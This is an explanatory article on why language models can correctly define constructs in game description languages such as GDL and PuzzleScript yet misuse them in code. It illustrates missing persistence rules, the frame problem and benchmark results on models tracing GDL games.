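# Why language models can explain a formal-language construct correctly and still misuse it in code

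## Game description languages and three ways to know a construct

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Such models answer questions about programming languages and also write programs in them, but a model may define a keyword correctly and then misuse it in code. This mismatch is easiest to see in languages for writing the rules of games, because anyone can run the game and find out what each rule does.

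A small invented case shows the pattern. PuzzleScript is a language for making puzzle games on a grid, and one of its keywords is `late`. Suppose someone asks a model what `late` means, and the model answers that a rule marked `late` runs at the end of a turn, after the pieces have moved. The answer is right, and PuzzleScript's *Rules 101*, an introductory page of the language's documentation, gives the same account. The person then asks for a game in which three crates vanish as soon as the player pushes them into a row. The model writes:

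```
[ Crate | Crate | Crate ] -> [ | | ]
```

This rule removes three adjacent crates. It lacks the word `late`, so the engine applies it before the pieces move, when the third crate is not yet in place. The completed row then stays on the board until the next turn. The model's previous answer contained all the information needed to avoid this mistake.

This can happen because language models generate text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model produces both English definitions and PuzzleScript rules this way. A definition can influence the rule that follows it, since it is part of the text so far, but no step checks that the two agree. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the limits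 of machine learning, describes practical code generation as a division of labour in which the model proposes candidate programs and an independent checker, such as a compiler or a test suite, confirms or rejects them. A definition in English usually has no such checker, so a reader has to judge it.

A construct is a keyword, operator or rule form of a formal language, with a fixed meaning. Examples are `late` and the arrow in the rule above. A language's syntax determines which texts are valid programs, and its semantics determines what those programs do. The crate rule is syntactically valid, but its semantics differs from what the person asked for. An interpreter is the program that runs code in a language, so it determines what the code means.

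PuzzleScript is a domain-specific language, a small formal language for one kind of task. Database query languages and circuit notations are also domain-specific languages. *DSL-Bench* (2026), a study of code generation in such languages, warns that their notation may look familiar, but its meaning comes from the tools that process it. Related languages, or two versions of one language, can give the same notation different behaviour. A game description language is a domain-specific language for writing the rules of a game so that a program can run them.

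### Stating, tracing and writing

There are at least three ways to know a construct such as `late`. Stating is saying what the construct means. Tracing is working out what given code does, for example by looking at a rule and a board and saying whether the crates are still there after the push. Writing is producing code that uses the construct, for example by putting `late` in front of the right rules in a new game.

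A request for a definition names the construct, and the answer takes a sentence or two, often close to sentences in manuals and tutorials. Tracing also requires keeping track of where the pieces are and which other rules apply, and a mistake about any of these makes the result wrong even if the definition is clear. When the task is to write code, the request doesn't name the construct. In the crate example, the request said "as soon as", and the writer had to recognise that those words called for `late`. Conversely, a programmer who has seen many PuzzleScript games might put `late` in front of every rule that makes things vanish, and be right each time, without being able to say in what order the steps of a turn happen.

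Research on ordinary programming languages has recorded failures at several of these points. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a model adding error handling to a method that sends a web request. The model worked out the right condition, put the check in the right place and called the right constructor, but it also used three names that the project does not define, so the code did not compile. The model may simply not have known the project's vocabulary, so this is not a clear case of misusing a construct it understood. The study separates this kind of failure from those in which the code compiles but the check tests the wrong property.

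*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on writing C++ functions from public requirements documents. Before writing each function, the model set out in a few steps how it would implement it. Among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, such as a test for empty input, half or more contained no check that the researchers' automatic test recognised. That test was coarse because it matched patterns in the code, and the models were far weaker than the leading ones of the time. A plan to add a check to one function is also different from a definition. Still, the result shows that the reasoning a model writes before a program may do little to constrain the program.

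Models also make errors when tracing code. *PyMETA* (2026) compares models' claims about students' Python programs with the Python interpreter's results. One model labeled the line `return'100'` a syntax error because it lacks a space, and cited the Python style guide. The label was based on how the code looked, but Python runs the line without error.

Models often apply in code the principles they can state. *SoK* (2026), a review of work on secure code generation, uses the term "knowledge-actuation gap" for cases where a model recognises a security principle in words but fails to implement it. It also reports that in the majority of cases the model knew the secure practice and implemented it, and the attack failed. Models' explanations also vary in quality. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) graded nine models on explaining programming-language concepts,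 separately from writing and repairing OCaml code. The graders put 80% of the explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini in their top category, while the middle and lower tiers of models averaged B and B minus. A model that writes bad code may therefore lack the definition too, so an experimenter has to check whether the model can explain the construct before attributing the error to a knowledge-actuation gap.

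### GDL

The Stanford Logic Group developed the Game Description Language (GDL) for general game playing, a field in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game when a match begins and must play it without human help. GDL has been the standard language for academic research in the field since 2005.

A GDL description is a list of facts and rules, in any order. A fact is a plain statement, such as `role(x)`, which means that x is a player. A rule has the form `head :- body` and means that the head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, and a variable must take the same value everywhere in its rule. (Many papers use an equivalent notation with brackets and `<=`.) GDL also follows the closed-world assumption, under which whatever cannot be derived from the rules counts as false. An author therefore never writes that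 a move is forbidden, because any move that no rule makes legal is illegal.

Authors choose most of the names in a game description freely, but a few keywords have fixed meanings, and GDL restricts where they may appear. The restrictions below follow *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025).

| Keyword | Meaning | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| `role(P)` | P is a player | only in facts |
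| `init(F)` | F holds in the initial position | only as a head; may not depend on `true`, `does`, `legal`, `next`, `terminal` or `goal` |
| `true(F)` | F holds in the current position | only in bodies |
| `legal(P, M)` | P may make move M in the current position | may not depend on `does` |
| `does(P, M)` | P makes move M in the current position | only in bodies |
| `next(F)` | F will hold in the next position | only as a head |
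| `terminal` | the current position ends the game | may not depend on `does` |
| `goal(P, N)` | P gets N points in the current position, on a scale from 0 to 100 | may not depend on `does` |

One relation depends on another if the second appears in the body of a rule that defines the first, or if a chain of other rules leads from the first to the second. An author therefore cannot get around a restriction on `does` by moving it into a helper rule.

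These restrictions follow from the way an interpreter runs a turn. Call the rules *G*, the set of facts that hold in the current position *S*, and the players' chosen moves *A*. To find the legal moves, the interpreter wraps each fact in *S* in the keyword `true`, adds the results to *G*, and collects everything of the form `legal(P, M)` that follows. Nobody has moved yet, so a `legal` rule that depended on `does` would refer to moves that do not exist. Once the players have chosen, the interpreter adds their moves as `does` facts and computes the new position:

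$$u(A,S)=\{\,f \mid G\cup S^{\mathrm{true}}\cup A^{\mathrm{does}}\models \mathrm{next}(f)\,\}$$

The new position consists of every fact *f* for which `next(f)` follows from the rules, the old position and the moves. The interpreter then discards the old position. Facts don't carry over automatically, so a description also needs persistence rules to keep a fact true when no move changes it.

The formula shows why `true` is not allowed as the head of a rule. A programmer used to assigning values to variables might try to pass the turn from x to o with `true(control(o)) :- true(control(x))`. In logic, that line means that whenever x has the turn, o also has it in the same position. The correct rule has `next(control(o))` as its head.

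English accounts of such restrictions can be understood despite small errors. In *A Temporal Proof System for General Game Playing*, Thielscher and Voigt (2010) reverse one of them, writing that `does` must not depend on `legal`, but two pages later they rely on the correct version, in which `legal` must not depend on `does`. A reader who knows the language easily corrects the mistake, whereas an interpreter runs a reversed rule as written.

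Tic-tac-toe supplies a compact example of a rule. This one comes from a university lecture by Strass (2026), in *Game Description Language*:

```
legal(P, mark(X, Y)) :- true(cell(X, Y, b)) & true(control(P))
```

In English, the rule is "Player P may mark the cell at X, Y if that cell is currently blank and it is currently P's turn." The letter `b` stands for blank, and `&` means "and". The rule's author chose the names `cell` and `control`, which are not keywords.

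Tracing the rule at the start of the game means finding every set of values that satisfies its body. All nine cells are blank, and `control(x)` is the only fact about whose turn it is, so P must be x while X and Y can name any cell. The rule yields nine legal moves for x and none for o. In GDL all players move at once, so a separate rule gives o a move called `noop`, which does nothing. After x takes the centre, the turn passes to o, and the first rule yields eight moves for o.

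Writing the rule takes more than knowing what `legal` means. Suppose an author forgets that the cell must be blank and leaves only `true(control(P))` in the body. GDL requires every variable in a head to appear in some positive condition of the body, and X and Y no longer do, so a checker can reject the rule. If the author fixes this by adding `index(X) & index(Y)`, which only requires X and Y to be numbers from 1 to 3, the rule is valid again but lets players choose occupied cells.

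The effect of that choice depends on other rules in the description. In Strass's version of the game, a new mark appears only on a blank cell, so choosing an occupied one changes nothing and amounts to a pass, which tic-tac-toe does not allow. Thielscher and Voigt leave that condition out of their rule for new marks, which is safe as long as the `legal` rule prevents players from choosing occupied cells. With the faulty `legal` rule, a cell in their version would hold both an x and an o. So although the definition of `legal` fits on one line of a table, the effect of a `legal` rule depends on the whole program.

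Validity is a weak standard. He and colleagues give a game for one player with two actions, `l` and `r`. Action `l` leads to a loss and `r` leads to a win, but only `l` is legal. The description obeys every restriction in the table, yet the player can never win. Competitions in general game playing therefore also require well-formedness, which means that every player has a legal move until the game ends, the game always ends, and for each player some sequence of moves by all the players leads to a win.

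### Ludii and PuzzleScript

GDL has no built-in idea of a board, a piece or a line of three, so an author has to construct each one out of logic. *Ludii* (Piette, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) presents a system of the same name that instead builds games from ludemes, which are named concepts such as "board", "piece" and "line". A description nests these concepts under players, equipment and rules. For tic-tac-toe, `(play (to Mover (empty)))` lets the player whose turn it is place a piece on any empty cell, and `(end (line 3) (result Mover Win))` gives that player the win for a line of three. The description doesn't mention draws, but if the board fills up, both players have to pass and the system declares a draw by default. Piette and colleagues count each word or symbol as one token, and put tic-tac-toe at 24 tokens in Ludii and 381 in GDL, and chess at 548 and 4,392. Ludii descriptions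 can be so short because the system generates its grammar from its own Java source code, and each ludeme stands for a piece of Java that a game's author never sees. A Ludii author therefore has to know more in advance than a GDL author about what each word does.

PuzzleScript, which the game developer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013, describes puzzles on a grid by rules for replacing patterns. The rule `[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]` says that when a player next to a crate moves towards it, the crate moves the same way. With the arrows reversed, `[ < Player | Crate ] -> [ < Player | < Crate ]` makes the crate follow a player who walks away from it. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) explains that a game is a single file, with sections for the objects, the objects that may not overlap, the rules, the conditions for winning and the levels. The engine applies the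 rules in order, repeating each one until it no longer changes anything, then moves the pieces, and then applies the `late` rules. PuzzleScript's documentation warns against a rule that makes a sprite and the player swap places whenever they are in line. The rule reads well in English, but each swap sets up the next one, so the engine repeats it forever.

### Why these languages suit the question

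A few keywords and restrictions cover most of GDL, so a researcher can ask a model about every construct and then test each one in use. A GDL description is also self-contained, apart from its keywords. The model that invented three names in the web-request example may have lacked information about the project, but a model given a GDL description has all the rules of the game. Whoever writes the description chooses the other names, so an experimenter can replace `cell` and `control` with meaningless words without changing the game. This removes cues that a model could use to recall tic-tac-toe, but leaves the task the same for a model that applies the rules as written.

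Most importantly, researchers can check a model's work by running the code. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, use a GDL simulator to determine what follows from a position and a set of moves, so no human grader has to decide whether a model traced the rules correctly. To test how well a model writes GDL, a researcher can run the model's game alongside a trusted version and look for the first position where they differ.

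This choice of languages has two drawbacks. Domain-specific languages often have fewer public examples than Python or Java, as *DSL-Bench* notes, so a model may write one badly because it has seen little of it, however well it can define the constructs. An interpreter also shows only what code does, not what its author intended. Earle, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *ScriptDoctor*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini generate PuzzleScript games and used a search program to test whether they could be solved. The most complex games tended to be solvable despite broken rules, or even because of them. In one game by GPT-4o, the search program found a solution that exploited a wizard's power to destroy walls to move a second character into place. A test of writing therefore needs a description of the intended game that is precise enough to compare with what the code does.

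## One GDL rule, from correct explanation to faulty game

The keyword `next` has a short definition. The very small game in this section shows how a writer can know that definition and still get the code wrong. The game is an illustration, not recorded model output.

### The two-lamp game

The game has one player and two lamps, a and b. At the start, a is on and b is off. On each turn the player toggles one lamp. The player wins when both lamps are on, so the quickest way to win is to toggle b.

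Suppose a writer, human or model, first explains the keyword: "`next(F)` means that F will hold in the following position. Only facts that a `next` rule derives will hold there, and everything else will be false." This is correct. The same writer then produces this description:

```
role(p)
lamp(a)
lamp(b)
init(on(a))
legal(p, toggle(L)) :- lamp(L)
next(on(L)) :- does(p, toggle(L)) & ~true(on(L))
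terminal :- true(on(a)) & true(on(b))
goal(p, 100) :- terminal
goal(p, 0) :- ~terminal
```

The sign `~` means "not", so `~true(on(L))` holds when lamp L is off. Under the description's only `next` rule, a lamp comes on if the player toggles it while it is off.

At the start, the position consists of one fact, `on(a)`. When the player toggles b, the interpreter works from `true(on(a))` and `does(p, toggle(b))`. The only `does` fact concerns b, so L must be b. Lamp b is off, so the other condition also holds, and the interpreter derives `next(on(b))`. It can't derive `next(on(a))`, because that would require `does(p, toggle(a))`. The new position is therefore just `on(b)`, which means lamp a has gone out although the player never touched it.

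The rule lights a lamp only on a turn when the player toggles it, and the player toggles one lamp per turn, so at most one lamp is on after any move. The player can therefore never win, and the game never ends.

The description lacks a persistence rule, which would keep a lamp on if it is on already and the player leaves it alone:

```
next(on(L)) :- true(on(L)) & ~does(p, toggle(L))
```

With this rule added, toggling b at the start now leaves both lamps on, so the player wins in one move. The original rule still derives `next(on(b))`, and the new rule derives `next(on(a))` because `true(on(a))` holds and `does(p, toggle(a))` does not.

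| Lamps on before | Move | Lamps on after, faulty version | Lamps on after, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | toggle a | none | none |
| a | toggle b | b | a and b |
| b | toggle a | a | a and b |
| b | toggle b | none | none |
| none | toggle a | a | a |
| none | toggle b | b | b |

The two versions differ only where a lamp is on and the player toggles the other one. Turning a lamp off requires no rule. When the player toggles a lit lamp, neither `next` rule derives that it is on, so it goes out. A lamp that is off and untouched stays off for the same reason. The faulty description would be correct for a game with one lamp, since every move would toggle that lamp, so testing it on such a game would not have revealed the error.

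### Persistence rules differ from game to game

Knowing that a persistence rule is necessary isn't enough to write the correct one. A simpler candidate for the lamps is `next(on(L)) :- true(on(L))`, which keeps every lit lamp on. The player still wins in one move, so the game would pass a test that only checks for a win, but nobody can turn a lamp off.

In another game, an unconditional rule like that can be right. The tic-tac-toe description by Thielscher, in *Translating General Game Descriptions into an Action Language*, contains the rule `next(cell(M,N,Z)) :- true(cell(M,N,Z))`, which keeps every mark where it is. This works because marks never leave the board, and because an empty cell in that description is simply one with no mark. Romero, Saffidine and Thielscher (2014), in *Solving the Inferential Frame Problem in the General Game Description Language*, describe the same game with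 an explicit fact for each blank cell. There, the unconditional rule would leave a cell both blank and marked after a move. Their rule therefore carries over a cell only if its row or its column differs from that of the cell the player has just marked:

```
next(cell(M,N,O)) :- does(P,mark(J,K)) & true(cell(M,N,O))
                     & (distinct(M,J) or distinct(N,K))
```

Here `distinct` means that two terms are different. It is easy to write `&` instead of `or`, because the English condition "a cell in a different row and column" sounds much the same as "a different cell". With `&`, if x marks the centre, only the four corners are still recorded as blank. The four edge cells lose their facts, and since the `legal` rule requires a blank cell, neither player can ever mark them.

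A persistence rule also has to account for every move that can change the fact. In one exercise from *Modeling Games in GDL*, a set of class notes from AGH University, buttons b and c both affect a fact called `q`, so its persistence rule requires that the player press neither. If someone later added another button that affected `q`, this rule would need another exception, which they might overlook while thinking only about the new button.

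A single GDL rule can sometimes preserve the whole position. *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014) describes a tic-tac-toe variant in which players cannot see each other's marks, so a player may try to mark an occupied cell. When that happens, the rule `next(F) :- not validmove, true(F)` carries every fact forward, including whose turn it is. Without the condition `not validmove`, the rule would also apply after successful moves, and the player who had just moved would keep the turn while the opponent also received it.

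### Why the rule is easy to leave out

The definition of `next` implies that the writer needs persistence rules but doesn't list them. To find the missing line, a writer has to go through the kinds of fact in the game, decide which should survive a move, and check that some rule derives each of those again. The request for the game gives little help. "A move toggles one lamp" describes a change, and the faulty rule is a fair translation of half of it. Someone asking for the game is unlikely to add that the other lamp stays as it was.

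Most programming languages also make this step unnecessary. In Python, a programmer might store the lamps and toggle b like this:

```
lamps = {"a": True, "b": False}
lamps["b"] = not lamps["b"]
```

After the second line, `lamps["a"]` is still `True`, because a value in Python stays the same until the program changes it. A programmer used to this writes down only what a move changes, but a GDL description also needs rules for what stays the same.

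In some notations for game rules, as in Python, anything a move doesn't change stays the same. *General Game Playing*, a 2024 workshop paper by Genesereth on teaching logic programming, describes tic-tac-toe with rules that list only what a move changes. One rule removes the blank from the marked cell and adds the player's mark. No rule mentions the other eight cells, which keep their contents. In that notation, the faulty lamp rule would become `toggle(L) :: ~on(L) ==> on(L)`. Toggling b would then leave a on, and the player would win. The rule would still be incomplete, but for the opposite reason, because the player would have no way to turn a lamp off. A writer used to listing only changes, which is correct in this notation, would make the missing-persistence error by doing the same in GDL, a language that looks closely related.

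People who teach and write GDL run into the problem too. AGH University's notes call how the state evolves "the most difficult part" of describing a game, because the author has to model the absence of change as well. In their tic-tac-toe example, three of the seven `next` rules only keep cells as they were. Świechowski and colleagues found a published game, *farmers*, that appears to lack two such rules. When a player buys or grows one kind of goods, the player's existing goods of any other kind disappear. The game remains playable, which may be why nobody had corrected it. Models given a finished description can also make the opposite error and keep facts that should disappear.

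### The frame problem

This difficulty is older than GDL, and researchers in logic-based AI have known it since 1969 as the frame problem. The problem is how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house, with one formula for the effect of painting an object and another for the effect of moving it. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, the formulas imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. Frame axioms can fill this gap by stating that moving an object preserves its colour and painting it preserves its position, but most actions leave most properties alone, so a domain with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* of them.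 Researchers instead wanted a general default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express such a default, because an exception has to remove a conclusion, and adding a formula in classical logic never does. Researchers have since developed other logics that handle the technical problem well enough for their purposes.

GDL keeps the frame axioms as persistence rules and combines them with the closed-world assumption. Thielscher points out that this combination is unusual. It also makes a forgotten axiom more harmful. In the painting example, a missing axiom leaves the object's colour undetermined, so a query for it would return no answer. In GDL, a missing persistence rule makes the fact false. The interpreter computes a complete new position in which lamp a is off, and the output doesn't show that a rule is missing.

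With variables, one persistence rule covers both lamps and would cover a hundred. But the interpreter still has to derive every surviving fact again on each turn, which slows down programs that play the games. Romero and colleagues automatically translate persistence rules into rules for the facts that become false, so a program can keep the rest without deriving them again. This made the program they tested faster on most of the competition games. The translation preserves the meaning of the original description, so it cannot supply a persistence rule that the game's author forgot.

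### What catches each kind of misuse

A writer can misuse GDL's keywords in ways that are much easier to detect. Suppose the writer wants the room to count as bright whenever both lamps are on, and adds this rule:

```
next(bright) :- next(on(a)) & next(on(b))
```

The rule means that the room will be bright if both lamps will be on. This makes sense and fits the definition of `next`. But GDL allows `next` only as the head of a rule, which the definition did not mention, so a validity checker can reject this line without looking at any other. The writer can instead use `bright :- true(on(a)) & true(on(b))`, which derives brightness afresh in each position and needs no persistence rule.

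A checker has to do more work when each line is acceptable by itself. Suppose the player may toggle b only after toggling a at some earlier point, and the writer tries this:

```
pressed(L) :- does(p, toggle(L))
legal(p, toggle(b)) :- pressed(a)
```

The keyword `does` may appear in the body of a rule, and the `legal` rule doesn't mention it. The fault appears only when a checker follows the dependencies from `legal` to `pressed` and from `pressed` to `does`. To correct it, the writer has to store the earlier move as a fact in the position:

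```
next(pressed(L)) :- does(p, toggle(L))
next(pressed(L)) :- true(pressed(L))
legal(p, toggle(b)) :- true(pressed(a))
```

The middle line is a persistence rule. Leaving it out removes an error that a checker can find and makes the description valid, but permission to toggle b then lapses after one turn, which the checker can't detect.

The original faulty game passes both checks. All its keywords are in permitted places, and none of `legal`, `terminal` and `goal` depends on `does`. Some systems return an interpreter's error message to a model so that it can try again, but this game produces no error message.

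A checker could look for missing persistence rules. Romero and colleagues define a frame rule as a `next` rule whose head contains a fact that also appears under `true` in its body. The checker could list every kind of fact that has no frame rule, and in the two-lamp game it would correctly list `on`. In their tic-tac-toe game, though, it would also list `control`, which records whose turn it is and correctly has no frame rule because it should lapse after every move. A game description doesn't show which facts its author meant to last, so the checker could only issue warnings for someone who knows the game to judge.

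A tester who knows what to expect can find the error in one move, by toggling b and seeing a go out. Random play is less informative, because the faulty game never ends and the corrected one can also go on forever if the player keeps toggling a. (The corrected game would need a turn limit to meet the competition requirement that every game ends.) Searching all reachable positions exposes the error here, because the faulty game has only three and none has both lamps on. In a large game, such a search may be impractical.

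Instead of playing the game, a designer can state a property in logic and have a program check it against every legal sequence of moves up to a given length. One logic for this lets a designer list properties that a game should have and properties it should not have. For the two lamps, the designer could list "after one move, the lamps are never both on" as a property the game should not have. The checker would find that the faulty game has this property and the corrected one does not.

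He and colleagues also developed a method that searches for the set of changes to the `legal` and `next` rules with the lowest total weight that gives a game the specified properties. If this were the only property the designer had specified, and every change had the same weight, the method would not choose the persistence rule, which takes three changes when written out for lamp a, one for the head and one for each of the two conditions. It could instead add the bare fact `next(on(a))`, which takes one change and keeps lamp a on forever. Toggling b would then win the game, as the designer asked, but the player could no longer turn lamp a off. To rule out this repair, the designer would also have to specify that lamp a can go out.

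## Applying given game rules step by step

Forgetting a persistence rule is a mistake in writing a game description. To study tracing, or applying the rules step by step, separately, researchers can give a model a finished description and ask what its rules imply. Świechowski and colleagues did this in February 2026 with 35 GDL games, ranging from tic-tac-toe on a large board to chess, and computed the correct answers with a GDL simulator.

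The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and the others from 2025. They picked the games from a pool of 86, favouring extreme ones, such as those with very large positions or with very high or low scores in a trial run. The averages below therefore cover a mix of unusually easy and unusually hard games.

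### Four tasks and two scores

Every prompt contained the complete game description. In one task, the model also received a position and the players' moves, and had to give the next position. In another, it received only a position and had to list every legal move. A third task supplied a sequence of moves to apply from the start of the game, so the model first had to work out the starting position from the `init` facts. In the hardest task, the model had to choose a legal sequence of moves itself and give the final position. The prompts asked for the answer alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reasons at length before its visible answer, but Llama 3.3 had to give the new position straight away, which may account for part of its low scores.

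The researchers scored each answer in two ways. The first score measures how far two sets of facts overlap:

$$J=\frac{|Y\cap Y'|}{|Y\cup Y'|}$$

Here *Y* is the set of facts the simulator derives and *Y′* is the set the model gives. In the two-lamp game, if both lamps should be on and the model answers only `on(b)`, the sets share one fact out of two, so *J* is 0.5. The other score, exact match, is the share of answers for which *J* equals 1. Answers that the software could not parse or that contained an illegal move scored zero on both.

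Overlap can stay high for a large position even when the model gets a fact wrong. If a position has 66 facts and the model replaces one with a wrong fact, the correct and predicted sets share 65 of 67 distinct facts, so *J* is 0.97. Llama 3.3 averaged 0.973 on the next position in chess, but only 15% of its positions were entirely right. Exact match is a better measure of whether a model could run a game, because a single wrong fact can change which moves are legal.

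| Exact match, average over 35 games | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Position after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choosing five moves and giving the position | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was thus very good at applying a given move to a given position but had more trouble finding the legal moves. In chess, it gave the exact next position in 85% of trials but the exact list of legal moves in only 15%. Świechowski and colleagues suggest this is because a position forms one coherent concept, whereas each legal move is a separate one. Applying a move may also be easier because the move fixes the values of many variables in the `next` rules. To list the legal moves, a model has to try every piece and every square,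 and a single omission makes the list wrong.

### Errors in tracing

In some of their errors, the two Gemini models kept facts that should have disappeared, the reverse of what happens when a persistence rule is missing. In two small versions of checkers, the starting position has facts for both black and white squares, but the rules renew only the black ones. The white squares should disappear after one move, but the models often kept them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right every time when it was given a position from the smallest version and one move to apply, but it was wrong in every trial of up to seven moves when it had to start from the `init` facts. After a single move from those facts, its average overlap was 0.53, about what an answer would score if it kept every white square.

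In *battlebrushes*, pieces may move only in the four cardinal directions, but the models sometimes chose diagonal moves. Although the game's `legal` rule relies on a condition, `adjacent`, that is defined elsewhere in the description, both Gemini models listed the legal moves perfectly in every trial. The diagonal moves must therefore have come from the task in which the models chose moves themselves. The same model could thus break a restriction while playing that it applied correctly when listing legal moves.

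Other errors concerned only the notation. In one game, a model wrote `score (blue, 5)` where GDL requires `(score blue 5)`. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly got the brackets wrong in *battlebrushes*, although it had identified all the relevant facts. This probably explains its results there. After five moves, its exact match and its average overlap were both 0.300, so every answer was either perfect or scored zero. A model that lost track of the game would usually get some facts right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model, got all of these positions right, which counts against Świechowski and colleagues' explanation that complex interactions amplify early errors.

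Llama 3.3 seems to have misapplied a single rule. Its average exact match was 13.4%, 8.9%, 13.3% and 12.9% after one, three, five and seven moves, but only 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.9% after two, four and ten. The researchers suggest that such fluctuations reflect chance or spurious correlations, but a drop at every even number seems too regular for that. On the large tic-tac-toe board, none of its positions after ten moves was exactly right, but the average overlap was 0.833, or 10/12. An answer with all ten marks in place and the wrong player to move would score exactly that. Llama 3.3 most likely recorded the marks correctly but always gave the turn to the second player.

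### The "farmers" game

In the study, the game *farmers* comes closest to showing a gap between what a model can state and what it does. Its description appears to lack two persistence rules, so when a player acquires a new kind of goods, the simulator applies the rules as written and removes the player's other goods. The models kept those goods, as if the missing rules were there. After the researchers had found the omission, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the description contained mistakes, and it identified the missing rules.

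So the model could find the omission in the text, but it simulated the game as though nothing were missing. The gap here is between stating what the rules lack and tracing what they do. Nobody asked the model to write a game, and a model that can name two missing rules might well have included them in its own description. The model also didn't define `next` in this exchange. It found a fault in one description, which requires knowing that facts need renewing but isn't the same as explaining the keyword.

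Świechowski and colleagues ran the simulations before asking about mistakes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could not use its own diagnosis when it traced the game. It might have traced the game correctly with that diagnosis. They recommend checking a model's understanding of the rules and validating intermediate positions, but they did not test whether either would have helped here.

The model may instead have simulated the game that the rules were meant to describe, as people often do when they see an obvious slip in a rulebook. The prompt asked for the "exact" position but didn't tell the model to reproduce mistakes in the rules. This would also account for the white squares in checkers, since no designer would want half of the board to disappear. The answers are still wrong, because GDL defines the next position as whatever the rules derive, but under this explanation the model chose the wrong game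 to simulate rather than misunderstanding `next`.

The scores don't show how often the silent correction happened. On *farmers*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about the next position in 95% of trials. It was also right in 95% of trials after one move from the start, but in only 30% after five moves. The correction changes the result only when a player who already holds goods acquires another kind, so it has more chances to cause errors in a longer game, but other mistakes will have contributed too. The samples are also small. Scores for individual games move in steps of five points, which fits 20 trials per game.

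### Rules that depend on other rules

Świechowski and colleagues measured 40 properties of the games and correlated them with each model's exact-match score, averaged over all the tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest correlation was with the maximum depth of the rules that produce the next position. Depth is the number of layers of other rules that a derivation passes through. A rule has depth 0 if all its conditions are plain facts, depth 1 if one of those conditions must be derived from another rule, and so on.

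In Othello, for example, whether a disc changes colour depends on whether the new disc captures it. That depends on whether a line of enemy discs runs between the new disc and another of the same colour, which requires checking each disc in the line. A mistake in one of these checks affects every conclusion that depends on it. The closed-world assumption makes this worse, because a model that overlooks one way of deriving a condition will take the condition to be false, and a rule that requires it to be false can then produce a wrong conclusion.

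Accuracy tended to fall as depth increased (correlation −0.53), and a straight-line relation with depth accounts for about 28% of the variation between games. For example, *Rendezvous_asteroids* has 47 rules that affect the next position, none of which depends on another, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact position after five moves in 95% of trials. *Qyshinsu* has 54 such rules, nested up to eight deep, and the model's answers were exact in 30% of trials. The number of facts in a position had almost no correlation with the model's accuracy (0.05).

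For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of rules correlated most strongly with accuracy (−0.60). The researchers conclude that each model has its own bottleneck, but the data support this only weakly. Games with deep rules also tend to have many rules and conditions, and the number of rules correlated with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy almost as strongly as depth did (−0.49). The two small checkers games, where white squares sharply lowered the scores, are also among the deeper ones. Separating depth from length would require versions of one game that differ only in depth, which the researchers propose as future work.

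### From one move to many

Long tasks multiply small risks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, if the steps are independent, and if it never recovers from an error, then it gets *t* steps right with probability

$$P(\text{all correct})=p^{\,t}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% when predicting the next position. At that accuracy per move, it would score about 80% after five moves (0.956⁵), but it scored 73.4%. The model may become less accurate as a game goes on, but the two tasks also differ. The next-position task gave it the current position, while the five-move task required it to work out the starting position as well. That alone made a difference, since exact match was 86.3% after one move from the start.

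Much of the shortfall comes from three games, the two small versions of checkers and *battlebrushes*, where white squares and misplaced brackets spoiled the answers. Without them, the five-move average rises to 79%. Raising the average next-position score for the other 32 games to the fifth power also gives 79%. The match is partly luck, because raising each game's score to the fifth power before averaging gives 82%. Still, compounding single-move errors explain most of the drop in accuracy over five moves in these 32 games.

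The formula fails badly when it starts from the result after one move. From Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.3%, it predicts 23% after ten moves, but the actual result was 70.3%, the same as after seven. Many of the failures after one move were in particular games, such as the small checkers games, where the model kept failing at every length, so the failures did not occur at random with each new move.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a much simpler task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model therefore had all the knowledge it needed and nothing to plan. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first step, but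 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the runs within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Larger models handled long records better, but not faulty ones. A model writing a program also has its own earlier rules in its context, so one misused keyword might make the next misuse more likely, though this experiment involved only sums.

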